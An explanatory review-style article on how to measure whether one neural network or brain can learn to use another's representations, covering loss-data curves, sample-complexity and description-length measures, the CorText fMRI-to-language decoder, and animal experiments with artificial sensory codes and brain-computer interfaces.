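In the first experiment, the predicted effects of stimulation correlated with the changes in behaviour (r = 0.58 and 0.53 in the two monkeys), but stimulation did not significantly shift the monkeys' choices in the intended direction overall. The second experiment used only one monkey because the signals from the other monkey's electrodes had deteriorated. Stimulation did shift this monkey's choices significantly (p = 0.043), but the model's predictions for individual sites had almost no relation to the results (r = 0.09).

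Mehrer and colleagues used the model to choose where to stimulate and which pictures to show, but they did not transfer the model's pattern of activity. They also lacked the time to test randomly chosen sites and pictures, so it's unclear how much the model's choices contributed to the shift. A similar control would be just as important in a full reverse substitution, because even crude stimulation can produce specific experiences. Mehrer and colleagues describe an epilepsy patient who, when doctors stimulated a face-selective region, saw illusory faces on top of whatever was in view. An animal that chose "face" after receiving a model's pattern might be responding only to current in the right place, so researchers would need to show that a scrambled pattern of the same strength doesn't work as well.

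## How is it measured whether a system learns to use another's representations?

In the stitching and substitution experiments, the receiver's readout stayed frozen. A test of learned compatibility lets the receiver change, and measures how little data or training it needs before it can use the donor's activity well. A figure such as "300 examples" means little by itself, so researchers have to fix five things first:

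1. The receiver, including the weights it starts with.
2. The parts of the receiver that may change, and the procedure that changes them.
3. The task, and the collection of stimuli for training and testing.
4. The performance required, such as 80% accuracy on new photographs.
5. The budget, which is the largest number of examples or training steps allowed.

If the budget runs out before the receiver reaches the required performance, researchers learn only that the cost is higher than the budget.

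The result depends on both the donor and the receiver. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) makes the same point about probes, whose performance reflects both the representation and the observer fitted to it. An experiment in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) shows how much the receiver can matter. Pairs of networks learned a game in which a sender described an object's attributes in invented symbols and a receiver worked out the attributes. The researchers then froze the senders, trained new receivers from scratch and measured learning speed by the area under the curve of accuracy against epochs (passes through the data). Receivers tended to learn faster from languages that gave each attribute its own position in the message. The rank correlation between this property and learning speed was 0.87 for receivers of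 the original design, 0.71 for a smaller version and only 0.35 for a different type of network.

That study counted passes through the data. Counting examples can give a different answer, because a receiver may go over the same few examples many times. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) describes a more demanding variant, in which new listeners use the fixed language to learn a task other than the one it developed for.

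Stitching scores don't normally measure how hard the map is to learn. Researchers train the map on all the examples they have and report how well the stitched network performs. Almudévar and Ortega define the stitching loss as the lowest loss that any permitted map achieves, however hard that map is to find. Sexton and Love fitted each map for one of their fMRI datasets on 1,050 photographs, but an equally good map fitted on ten would have scored the same. Counting the examples needed to fit the map would come close to measuring learned compatibility, although the receiver's own weights would still be frozen.

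### The loss-data curve

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, plot loss on held-out examples against the number of training examples. To draw this loss-data curve, researchers train on random samples of several sizes, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 examples. At each size, they average the held-out loss over several samples and starting points. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct answer. With natural logarithms, it is 0 when p is 1 and about 0.69 when p is one half.

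The height of the curve after n examples is L(A_Z, n), where Z is the representation and A is the training procedure. Whitney and colleagues started each run with a new, untrained probe. To measure learned compatibility, A would instead be the receiver's own training procedure, starting from the receiver's existing weights.

Many studies compare representations at one dataset size, which can be misleading because loss-data curves can cross. Whitney and colleagues give an artificial example. Each input is a string of bits, and its label depends on whether a hidden selection of those bits contains an odd number of ones. One representation is a copy of the label that is sometimes wrong, and the other is the raw string. If the copy is wrong 10% of the time, it gives 90% accuracy from the start and never improves. With 50 bits, the raw string is of little use at first, but a learner that knows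 the form of the rule can work out the hidden selection from about 60 examples and then make no mistakes.

A similar reversal occurred with handwritten digits from MNIST. One representation came from a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, and another from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress pictures and reconstruct them.

| Representation of the digit | Loss after 60 examples | Loss after 31,936 examples | Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 |
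|---|---|---|---|
| Late layer of the CIFAR-10 network | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 |
| Autoencoder's eight-number code | 0.70 | 0.13 | More than 31,936 |

The autoencoder's code was the best of the three with 60 examples and the worst with 31,936. None supported good predictions with 60 examples, so it was too early to rank them at that size.

### Epsilon sample complexity and surplus description length

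The last column of the table gives the epsilon sample complexity, which is the smallest number of examples that brings the loss down to a chosen tolerance ε:

εSC(Z) = min { n : L(A_Z, n) ≤ ε }.

Researchers usually know only roughly how many examples are needed to cross the threshold. Whitney and colleagues tested 20 dataset sizes, each about 1.6 times the one before, so the CIFAR-10 features may have crossed it anywhere between about 2,170 and 3,395 examples.

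Their other measure, surplus description length (SDL), also counts how far the loss is above the tolerance along the way:

SDL(Z) = Σ max(0, L(A_Z, n) − ε), summed over n = 1, 2, 3, …

The name "surplus description length" (SDL) comes from data compression. If two people share a predictor, one can send the other a label in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the predictor gives that label, so better predictions shorten the message. Suppose one person sends the labels one at a time, and both retrain the predictor after each. SDL is how much longer the whole message is than it would be if they had used a predictor with loss ε from the start.

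The two measures can rank representations differently. Suppose ε is 0.1 and one code gives losses of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 after one to four examples, while another gives 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 after one to five. The first code has the lower sample complexity, 4 against 5, but the higher SDL, 1.4 against 0.7. Sample complexity suits a receiver that is useful only once it reaches the threshold, whereas SDL also reflects how close the loss is to the threshold before then.

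SDL builds on a measure from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020), which has no threshold and adds up the full message length for a dataset. Voita and Titov trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on from the activity of the language model ELMo. Accuracy was 97.8% with a layer of the trained model and 95.7% when random weights replaced everything above the word embeddings, the model's first layer. The message lengths were much further apart, at 192 and 294 kilobits. In another test, each word was given a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe on the embeddings was more accurate on these labels than on the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the message was far longer, at 302 kilobits against 173. The probe could memorise the random labels, but it needed many more examples to do so.

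Whitney and colleagues object that the full message length still depends on the size of the dataset. In their test on ELMo, the message was shorter for the embeddings with 461 examples, but shorter for the layer above with 474,838. They recommend that benchmarks fix the task, the training procedure and ε. One way to choose ε is to train a large model on the raw data and use the loss it reaches. For learned compatibility, another reasonable choice is the loss the receiver reaches with its own activity.

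Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that SDL can require effectively unlimited data and knowledge of the best possible loss. The version with a chosen ε mostly avoids this, since it needs only enough data to reach ε. Their alternative, excess description length, replaces the best possible loss with the loss the trained model actually reaches:

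EDL = (sum of the losses during the first pass through the data) − n × (final loss on new examples).

This measure can always be computed, but it reflects how much the receiver learned, so a low value is ambiguous. A receiver that could use the donor's code from the start and one that never learned to use it would both score close to zero. Researchers would therefore also need to report the final loss.

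### Usable information leaves out the cost of learning

Usable information also takes the receiver's limits into account. It measures how much seeing a representation lowers the best average loss that a permitted family of predictors, V, can reach. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) shows why V matters with the example of an encrypted message. The message contains everything in the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decipher it, but ordinary language-processing programs can extract almost nothing from it. If V contains only linear predictors with a fixed level of Gaussian noise, usable information equals the variance that the best linear regression explains. Linear predictivity estimates the same kind of quantity, with the other system's activity as the target.

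The definition compares the best predictors in V, regardless of how much data is needed to find them. On a loss-data curve, this corresponds to the level the curve approaches with unlimited data, provided that training can find the best predictor.

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias*, simulated two populations of neurons that encoded the same stimulus, one with smooth responses and the other with responses that changed rapidly as the stimulus changed. With 12 examples, a linear readout of the smooth code learned a smooth target almost perfectly, while a readout of the other code did badly. For a rapidly varying target, the readout of the rapidly changing code did better. With 120 examples, readouts of both codes learned both targets perfectly, so the codes had the same linearly usable information even though they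 differed in how many examples a readout needed to learn each target.

Xu and colleagues prove that the error in an estimate of usable information typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples. But for linear predictors, their bound on this error depends only on N, the maximum size of the inputs and targets, and a limit on the weights. If the smooth and rapidly varying codes had the same maximum size, the bound would be the same for both, despite the large difference between them at 12 examples.

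### Four inputs to one receiver

In a hypothetical test of learned compatibility, the receiver is the later half of a network trained to name everyday objects, and the donor is a layer of another network. The receiver must learn to name ten species of bird with 80% accuracy on new photographs, using at most 10,000 labelled photographs. A new linear layer feeds 1,000 numbers per photograph into the receiver, and training may change this layer and all the receiver's weights.

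Suppose the receiver needs 300 photographs when it gets the donor's code. That might only mean that the task is easy. The researchers therefore repeat the training from the same starting weights with three other inputs, each converted to 1,000 numbers:

- The raw input is the pixels of the photograph.
- The random features are the activity of an untrained network with the donor's design.
- The scrambled code is the donor's activity after a fixed nonlinear mixing that keeps all the information but rearranges the distances between photographs.

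Here are two possible outcomes.

| Input to the receiver | Photographs needed, outcome A | Photographs needed, outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's code | 300 | 300 |
| Raw input | 4,000 | 280 |
| Random features | 2,500 | 320 |
| Scrambled code | 7,000 | 310 |

With the donor's code, the receiver needs 300 photographs in both outcomes, but only outcome A supports a claim of compatibility. In outcome B, the receiver learns about equally fast from every input, so its speed with the donor's code is no evidence that the code suits it. In outcome A, the receiver needs 3,700 fewer photographs with the donor's code than with pixels. Most of that reduction comes from the donor's training, since random features from the same design still require 2,500. The scrambled code contains exactly the same information as the original but requires 7,000 photographs, so the difference must come from how the donor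 organises that information.

The scrambling has to be strong enough to affect how well the receiver learns. Bordelon and Pehlevan randomly rotated the recorded activity of about 20,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, and a linear readout learned equally well from the original and the rotated versions. The new linear layer in the example could also undo a rotation. Shuffling which activity pattern belongs to which photograph is too strong, because it destroys the information and any informative code would beat it.

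Outcome A still doesn't show whether the code suits this receiver in particular or would be easy for any learner to use. The researchers could check by resetting the receiver's weights to random values and training it again on the donor's code. If it still needed about 300 photographs, its earlier training would have contributed little. If the donor is a brain, the comparison also has to allow for noise in the recording, which pixels don't have. The researchers could, for example, add noise to the other inputs until they are about as reliable as the recording.

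### Why high-variance directions are faster to learn

Linear regression theory explains much of why codes with the same information can differ in how quickly a system learns from them. In Bordelon and Pehlevan's model, a readout neuron takes a weighted sum of a population's activity and learns by adjusting the weights. After each example, the weight on each neuron changes in proportion to the readout's error multiplied by that neuron's activity. Strongly varying activity therefore changes the weights much faster than weak activity does.

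Researchers can divide a population's activity into uncorrelated directions, with variance λ_k along direction k. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, calculated how much of the target's component along each direction a readout learns, on average, from n examples:

share learned = nλ_k / (nλ_k + κ).

The quantity κ depends on the number of examples, any penalty on large weights and the variances of all the directions, but it is the same for every direction. If one direction has nine times the variance of another, the readout will have learned three quarters of the component along the higher-variance direction by the time it has learned a quarter of the component along the other.

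In the earlier example with four photographs, the model's activity varied nine times as much with the kind of object as with the direction it faced, and the neurons' activity did the reverse. The theory therefore suggests that a readout would learn "dog or car" faster from the model and "left or right" faster from the neurons, although both distinctions can be read from either system.

What matters is how much of the target lies along the high-variance directions. Canatar and colleagues measure this with the cumulative power

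C(k) = (v_1² + … + v_k²) / (v_1² + v_2² + …),

where v_k is the size of the target's component along direction k and the directions run from highest variance to lowest. They compared telling 0s from 1s with telling 8s from 9s in MNIST, using a form of regression equivalent to training an extremely wide two-layer network. The variances were very similar for the two tasks, but C(k) rose faster for 0s and 1s, and so did performance. Bordelon and Pehlevan found the same pattern in the mouse recordings. A linear readout needed fewer examples to learn a coarse division of grating orientations than a fine one, as the theory predicted.

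Irrelevant activity also slows learning. If a code has N directions of equal variance and there is no noise or penalty on weights, the error after n examples is 1 − n/N of its starting value, even if the target depends on only one direction. After 50 examples, half the error remains with 100 directions and three quarters with 200. Stitching does not measure this slowdown, because the best map can give irrelevant units zero weight and researchers do not count the examples used to find it.

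These results make rescaling an important choice. Whitney and colleagues gave each representation zero mean and unit variance before training their probes, so that differences in scale would not disrupt learning. In the four-photograph example, rescaling each unit and neuron this way would make the two codes, and therefore the learning speeds, identical. Researchers should therefore state whether they treat scale as part of the donor's code or as something the receiver may adjust without it counting as learning.

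Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations*, approach the same problem by fitting a linear classifier to separate two categories. They measure how many examples fall in a thin strip around the classifier's boundary, relative to the size of the smaller category. Stretching the representation by a factor of two across the boundary halves this measure, because it moves examples away from the boundary, while stretching along the boundary leaves it unchanged. In tests on image features, the measure correlated at 0.78 to 0.83 with the number of labels needed, depending on how the researchers chose which examples to label. However, the measure may miss an effect found in the regression theory, where stretching an irrelevant direction raises κ and slows learning, even along the boundary.

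Both approaches mainly describe readouts trained on a fixed code. The regression theory extends to deep networks only in the limit of infinite width, so researchers still have to measure the curve for a receiver that changes many of its layers.

### When more examples increase the loss

Whitney and colleagues' method of finding the threshold assumes that loss never rises as data are added, but in regression it can. With N equal directions and noise of variance σ² in the labels, Canatar and colleagues' formula for the error becomes

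1 − a + σ²a / (1 − a), where a = n/N is less than 1.

With 100 directions and σ² = 0.1, the error is 0.6 after 50 examples but 1.0 after 90. It peaks near 100 examples, where the readout has just enough freedom to fit all the noise, and falls to 0.1 by 200. A tolerance of 0.6 would therefore give a sample complexity of 50, even though a receiver with 90 examples would exceed that tolerance. Parts of the target that the code can't express have the same effect as noise, so the peak could also appear when a brain recording misses some of the relevant neurons. Penalizing large weights lowers the peak.

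Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, trained a range of standard learning algorithms on tables of data and found that about 11% of the learning curves got significantly worse at some point as the training set grew. For one linear classifier, error peaked when the number of examples roughly equalled the number of dimensions, as in the regression theory. They used default settings, so careful tuning might remove some of these cases. A safer version of epsilon sample complexity would be the smallest tested training-set size after which the average loss stays below ε, with extra tests where the number of examples is close to the number of units or voxels.

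## How readily have models and brains learned to use unfamiliar codes?

Researchers have taught language models to use activity from image networks and human brains, and have taught animals to use electrical and light signals that follow an invented code. The receiving model or animal usually learned eventually. The experiments differ much more in how long learning took, what was allowed to change, and whether the same model or animal was also given a second code for comparison.

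### Image networks as donors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo and colleagues (2022) gave a frozen language model embeddings made from pictures. A frozen image network processed each picture, and a single linear map turned that network's activity into a few embeddings, which the language model treated as the start of a text. The researchers trained only the map, on about three million captioned pictures.

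They compared three image networks. One was trained on pictures alone, one on pictures with category labels, and one, a version of CLIP, on pictures with captions. All three conveyed visual properties to the language model about equally well, such as whether an animal was large or small. The two trained with labels or captions were better at conveying the category, such as hippopotamus or elephant. The language model never changed, so this tested stitchability rather than learned compatibility. It still showed that a model trained only on text could use image features after a linear translation.

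In later systems, the receiver was trained too. Liu and co-workers trained LLaVA in two phases (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). First they trained the same kind of linear map between two frozen networks, using about 595,000 captioned pictures. Then they also trained the language model, using about 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about pictures. The same two-phase plan has since worked with a brain as the donor.

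### CorText

Bosch, Anthes and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-language fusion enables interactive neural readout and in-silico experimentation*, built a system called CorText that answers questions about a photograph from the fMRI activity of someone who saw it. The receiver was Llama 3.1, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. CorText works as follows:

1. It divides the fMRI data into 100 regions of the cortex.
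2. A small network for each region, a brain tokenizer, turns that region's activity into 4,096 numbers, the format of one of Llama's embeddings.
3. The resulting 100 brain tokens go in front of a written question, such as "What is in this picture?"
4. Llama writes an answer, one token at a time.

The brain tokenizers are nonlinear and have far more freedom than the linear maps in most stitching experiments. Their second layers alone contain about 42 million adjustable weights. The researchers also made the tokenizers' task easier by restricting their output to the 921 directions that account for 95% of the variance among the embeddings of words in the training captions. The brain tokens therefore start out in the part of Llama's embedding space that caption words occupy.

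The researchers first trained the tokenizers for 20 passes through the data. They kept Llama's main weights frozen but let the settings that rescale activity between its layers change. In a second phase of two passes, they also trained a small set of additional weights that modify how Llama uses information from one token when processing another. Both phases trained the system to produce the correct answer, so this was a form of task-loss matching, and the brain tokens didn't have to resemble anything Llama receives from ordinary text. In Sexton and Love's experiment, by contrast, the classifier stayed frozen and the map had to reproduce the classifier's normal activity.

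The recordings came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, and each participant had a separate CorText model. A participant who finished the experiment saw about 9,000 training photographs three times each, and the responses to the three viewings were averaged. Each photograph came with five human captions and up to ten question-and-answer pairs. One person's data could therefore yield up to about 135,000 pairs of brain activity and text, but only about 9,000 different patterns of brain activity.

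### Captions and questions against controls

Bosch and colleagues tested the models on 515 photographs kept out of training. They scored the models' captions with CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well a caption fits a picture. For the first participant, the most common score was about 0.81, compared with an average of 0.87 for captions written by people who saw the photographs. A control model scored 0.46. Mistakes were often close to correct, such as describing a surfer as a skateboarder or a skier.

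Comparing CorText's most common score with the human average favors CorText, because a minority of bad captions lowers an average without changing the most common value. The supplement reports lower scores, 0.65 for the first participant and 0.38 for the control. The gap between CorText and the control is large in both sets of figures.

The questions were about details, such as how many objects were present or where they were. The researchers scored these answers by their similarity to the correct ones, using a separate model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. CorText's answers scored significantly higher than the control model's, and higher than its own answers did when shuffled among the photographs. This score is lenient, since "two dogs" and "three dogs" count as similar, but CorText's estimates of number were also more accurate than the control model's.

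For the control, Bosch and colleagues trained the same system on the first participant's data, shuffled across both photographs and points on the cortex. The control could learn what captions are usually like but nothing about any particular photograph, and it tended to produce roughly the same sentence every time. CorText's advantage shows that the recordings contain information about the photographs and that Llama can learn to use it. It doesn't show that the brain organises this information in a way that suits Llama, because any informative input would have beaten a shuffled control.

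The researchers didn't test the other baselines for learned compatibility, in which CorText would receive the photographs' pixels, the features of an untrained image network, or a nonlinearly scrambled copy of the brain activity. They also didn't vary the number of training photographs, so we don't know whether 9,000 was barely enough or far more than CorText needed. They did vary the language model, and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters did worse than the larger one with the same participant's data, so the scores depend on the language model as well as on the brain.

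Bosch and colleagues also altered the recordings before giving them to CorText. They found the 1% of points on the cortex that respond most selectively to faces, and raised the activity there in 20 recordings of scenes without people. The more they raised it, the more often CorText mentioned people. When they lowered the same activity in 20 recordings of scenes with people, CorText mentioned people less often. CorText had learned to treat activity in face-selective areas as a sign of people. This is a useful check that it relies on sensible signals, but it can't show what the participants' own brains do with that activity, because the researchers altered only the recordings.

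### Categories missing from training

A decoder could produce good captions by sorting brain activity into familiar groups and giving each group a stock description. To test for this, Bosch and colleagues trained three more models on the first participant's data, each without any photographs from one category (zebras, surfers or aeroplanes). Each model then described brain recordings from the category left out of its training.

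The model without zebras called them horses or giraffes and often got the setting right. The captions for all three missing categories were close in meaning to the human ones. The researchers also asked each model to choose between "zebra", "airplane" and "surfer". The models without zebras and without surfers were right every time they gave one of the three answers, and the model without aeroplanes was right 58.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The models gave another answer in 5.6% to 11.1% of cases.

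A model might have picked the missing category simply because it was the only one of the three it had never learned to recognise. Bosch and colleagues therefore trained a model without any of the three, and it also performed well, which rules out this explanation. But the three choices are very different and usually come with different backgrounds, so a model that detects a four-legged animal on grass can rule out "airplane" and "surfer" without any finer information about zebras. Llama had also learned the word "zebra", and that zebras resemble horses, from its earlier training on text.

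Even so, this is the best evidence in the study that CorText learned more than arbitrary labels. As in Sexton and Love's test with left-out categories, the map must have preserved some broad relations between categories that hold in both the brain activity and Llama's embeddings. The experiment used one person's brain and three categories, so it provides little evidence of how far those relations extend.

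### How much data a new person needs

CorText is trained anew for each person, and the dataset roughly shows how its performance depends on the amount of data. Participants 1, 2, 5 and 7 completed all the scanning sessions, and their caption scores in the supplement average 0.63. The other four, who saw fewer photographs, average 0.60. But participant 6, who missed some sessions, scored higher than two of the participants who completed them all, so differences between people matter about as much as the missing sessions.

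Decoders trained on several people need much less data from the next person. MindEye2 (Scotti et al., 2024), which reconstructs pictures from fMRI activity, was trained on seven people from the Natural Scenes Dataset and then adapted to the eighth with one hour of scanning. Earlier systems had used dozens of hours. Each person has a separate linear map into a common space, and the rest of the model is shared.

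Tang and Huth (2025), in *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, went further by using no language data from the new person. They trained decoders on other people who had listened to many hours of stories, then aligned the new person's brain activity with theirs using about an hour of recordings. The decoded text conveyed the gist of the stories that the new person heard but did not transcribe them, even when the alignment recordings came from films without any language.

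These savings matter for people who have lost the ability to speak. In *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, a survey of the field, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) say that sustained communication depends on manageable calibration, stable recordings and adaptation between sessions. They also warn against pooling scores from different studies, because picking a sentence from a list, recovering its meaning and transcribing it exactly are different tasks.

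A short calibration is mainly evidence of similarity between the new person's brain and those of the earlier participants. The shared part of the decoder has already learned to use human brain activity from many hours of data per earlier participant. If one further hour is enough for the new person, that shows their brain's code is close to the earlier participants', up to the kind of map used for alignment. It doesn't show that a language model or an image generator could easily learn to use brain activity from the start.

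### Monkeys and an arbitrary electrical code

Brains can also learn to use a fixed code. The clearest example is *A learning-based approach to artificial sensory feedback leads to optimal integration* (Dadarlat, O'Doherty and Sabes, 2015), in which two macaques reached for a target they couldn't see, with their own arm also hidden from view. Small currents through eight electrodes in the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and body position, indicated which way to move and how far.

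Dadarlat (2014), in *Artificial Sensory Feedback for Neural Prostheses*, gives the code in full. The researchers arbitrarily assigned each electrode one of eight directions, evenly spaced around a circle, whatever the nearby neurons normally respond to. If the target lay in direction θ from the hand, electrode i delivered pulses at the rate

f_i = (f₀ / 2)(1 + cos(θ_i − θ)),

where θ_i is the electrode's assigned direction and f₀ rises in proportion to the distance. With f₀ at 200 pulses a second, the electrode assigned to the target's direction delivers 200, its two neighbours 171 each, the electrodes at right angles 100 each, and the opposite one none. The rates changed continuously as the hand moved.

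The monkeys first learned the task from a field of moving dots, which showed the same direction and distance. The researchers then added the electrical signal and gradually made the dots less informative by having fewer move together. One monkey showed clear signs of combining the two signals after about 20,000 training trials and the other after about 40,000. At Dadarlat's estimate of 2.5 seconds of exposure per trial, that is about 14 and 28 hours of exposure. Neither monkey would yet start a reach from the electrical signal alone, so the researchers showed the target and dimmed it over many trials, and temporarily tripled its radius.

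By the end, the monkeys had averaged 65,000 trials over several months, or about 45 hours of paired exposure. They performed about as well with the electrical signal alone as with a display in which 15% to 25% of the dots moved together. The table gives the share of variance in the monkeys' first movements that the target's true position explained. For comparison, it also gives the results for the clearest dots each monkey saw in testing.

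| Target property | Monkey F, electrical signal | Monkey F, clearest dots | Monkey D, electrical signal | Monkey D, clearest dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Distance, far half of the area | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Distance, near half of the area | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

To check whether the monkeys had worked out the direction once and then searched at random, Dadarlat looked at reaches that missed and needed a second movement. The corrections followed the updated signal and were much more accurate than when the monkeys saw only dots moving at random. In another experiment, Dadarlat switched off some of monkey F's electrodes on certain trials. The errors suggested that the monkey's brain combined the rates across electrodes in roughly the mathematically correct way, instead of just following the strongest one.

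Both the meaning of the signal and the set of neurons that carried it were unfamiliar. *Area 2 of primary somatosensory cortex encodes kinematics of the whole arm* points out that the position of a target relative to the hand is very different from what this part of the brain normally encodes. But the form of the code was partly familiar. Neurons that encode movement often respond most to one direction and progressively less to directions further from it, and the cosine in the formula imitates this. Dadarlat suggests that the resemblance may have made learning faster. No second group of monkeys was given a less natural code, so the experiment can't show how much the resemblance helped.

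### Signals that need less training

Some artificial signals work immediately. *Creating new functional circuits for action via brain-machine interfaces* describes an experiment with rats that had learned to respond when something moved their whiskers. The first time they received electrical stimulation instead, they responded to that too. They needed no new examples, which suggests that the stimulation had something important in common with the natural signal. The rats then quickly learned to tell the two apart, so the signals were not the same to them.

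Most artificial signals require gradual training, according to the review *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*. Attempts to make them more natural have had mixed results. The researchers who studied area 2 had earlier stimulated the brain through electrodes near neurons whose preferred directions they knew, while a device bumped the monkey's arm. In one monkey, the stimulation shifted the perceived direction of the bump towards the neurons' preferred direction, but this did not replicate in other monkeys. Copying one known property of the natural code is evidently not enough to make a signal immediately readable, perhaps because each current activates many neurons with different preferences.

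Learning also depends on where the signal arrives. *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces* describes how owl monkeys learned to distinguish four patterns of stimulation in the hand area of the somatosensory cortex and used them to find food behind one of two doors. In a control experiment from the same line of research, stimulation of the posterior parietal cortex failed.

Learning can start slowly even when a code isn't foreign. Dadarlat compares the monkeys with adult cats that had grown up in darkness and so had never combined sight with sound. When researchers exposed the cats to paired flashes and noises, neurons in the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that combines the senses, began to integrate the two after about 3,600 pairings. After 37,800 pairings, or about an hour of exposure, some neurons responded more strongly to a pair than the sum of their responses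 to the flash and the noise alone. The cats needed thousands of examples even though they received natural signals through their own eyes and ears. They had only two combinations to learn, whereas the monkeys had to learn a continuous range of directions and distances.

### Brain-computer mappings that are easy or hard to learn

A brain-computer interface can also require the brain to produce an unfamiliar code. Electrodes record the activity of neurons, and a fixed formula, called the mapping, converts it into cursor movement. If researchers change the mapping, the animal has to find activity that works with the new one. *Structural constraints on learning in the neural network* (Martinez and Wang, 2015) describes evidence that a brain's existing organisation makes some mappings much harder to learn than others. It contrasts this evidence with earlier experiments, which had suggested that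 brains can learn almost any mapping.

The main evidence comes from Sadtler, Quick and colleagues' *Neural constraints on learning* (2014). They recorded 85 to 91 neural signals from the motor cortex of each of two monkeys. Neurons in a network do not vary independently, and ten patterns of joint activity captured most of the variation that the signals shared. Sadtler and colleagues call the space of these patterns the intrinsic manifold. Their mapping first converted the neural signals into the strengths of the ten patterns, then converted those strengths into the velocity of a computer cursor.

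This gave them two ways to change it. A within-manifold change shuffled the ten patterns, so that each pattern now had another's effect on the cursor. An outside-manifold change shuffled the neural signals before the first step, so that good control required neurons to vary together in new ways. For example, if two neurons nearly always rise and fall together, a within-manifold change might require the monkey to learn that a joint rise now moves the cursor left instead of right. An outside-manifold change might require it to raise one neuron's activity while lowering the other's.

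Each session began with the familiar mapping, followed by a changed mapping for 600 trials in one monkey and 400 in the other. Sadtler and colleagues scored learning from 0 (no improvement over the first trials with the new mapping) to 1 (a full return to normal performance). The monkeys generally regained good control in the 42 within-manifold sessions, but performance mostly stayed poor in the 54 outside-manifold sessions, and learning was significantly lower in both animals. When the familiar mapping returned, the monkeys were briefly worse at it after a within-manifold mapping but not after an outside-manifold one, another sign that they had adapted only to the within-manifold mappings.

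The comparison is convincing because Sadtler and colleagues matched the two kinds of change in other respects. Both kinds disrupted performance equally at first, moved the mapping by similar angles, and required similar changes in individual neurons' preferred directions. For one monkey, the researchers also shuffled the signals in ten groups, so that each kind of change had the same number of possible arrangements, about 3.6 million. The monkeys did not get better at learning outside-manifold mappings as the study went on.

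The limit applies to a few hours of practice. In later work, monkeys that practised the same outside-manifold mapping day after day learned it by producing new patterns of activity. Within-manifold learning needs no new patterns, because the monkey only links existing patterns to different movements. A network model in *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* reproduces the difference between the two kinds of learning when its connections change in response to an error signal that the network must itself learn.

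### Patterned light in mice

*Brain-machine interface learning is facilitated by specific patterning of distributed cortical feedback* (Abbasi, Lassagne and colleagues, 2023) compared codes for sending information to the brain. Mice controlled a virtual cursor with neurons in their motor cortex and received feedback about its position through patterns of light that made neurons in their somatosensory cortex fire. The somatosensory cortex is laid out as a map, with neighbouring patches responding to neighbouring parts of the body.

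In one version, the patch of light moved smoothly across this map as the cursor moved. In others, the pattern was not continuous in space and time. The mice learned the task only with the continuous version. This comparison is close to the scrambled-code control that CorText lacks, since the organisation of the signal changed while the task and the kind of receiver stayed the same. If the discontinuous patterns distinguished the cursor's positions equally well, the difference in learning must have come from how easily the mice could use them.

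### What learning speed can add

Dadarlat's monkeys learned an arbitrary assignment of directions to electrodes in about 45 hours, so it is hard to draw conclusions from success alone. If researchers replaced the cosine formula with activity from a layer of an image network, and a monkey learned to choose the right object in the same time, the result would be remarkable, but the monkey might have learned an arbitrary code just as quickly. CorText's success is hard to interpret for the same reason, because its tokenizers could probably learn many codes given 9,000 photographs and millions of adjustable weights.

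The monkey cursor experiments and the mouse experiments are more informative because they compare codes. In each, similar animals given similar tasks learned one code but failed to learn another in the same period. The result depends on the length of that period, since monkeys learned an outside-manifold mapping when they practised it for many days.

It's also unclear whether the continuous light suited the mouse's brain in particular or would have been easy for almost any learner. The light changed gradually with the cursor, and it moved the way activity does when something brushes along the skin or whiskers. Researchers could test these explanations by making the light move just as smoothly with the cursor, but across patches that aren't adjacent in the brain's map. If resemblance to natural touch helps, mice should learn this version more slowly. Researchers would first have to check that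 a simple artificial learner learns both versions equally easily.

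## How can correlation and substitution disagree?

Correlation scores give the most weight to the parts of a system's activity that vary most, but a readout may depend on a part that hardly varies. The two tests can therefore disagree sharply. In one small constructed case, linear CKA is almost perfect but substitution fails completely, while in another, CKA is low but substitution works exactly.

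### A high score with a failed substitution

Suppose a donor and a receiver process many photographs, half of which contain an animal. Each has a unit whose activity, s, follows the brightness of the photograph, with mean 0 and variance 1. The receiver also has a second unit, whose activity is 0.1 when there is an animal and −0.1 when there isn't. Brightness is unrelated to whether a photograph contains an animal. The receiver's readout outputs "animal" whenever the second unit's activity is positive, so it is always right.

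Averaged over photographs, XᵀX for the donor is 1, YᵀY for the receiver has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal, and YᵀX contains 1 and 0. The CKA formula gives

CKA = 1² / (1 × √(1² + 0.01²)) ≈ 0.99995.

Linear predictivity is also high, since the donor explains 1/1.01, or 99%, of the receiver's total variance. Researchers who scored each unit separately would notice that they couldn't predict the second one from the donor. But if the receiver's activity were rotated by 45 degrees, each unit would carry a little of the label, and the donor would explain 99% of each unit's variance.

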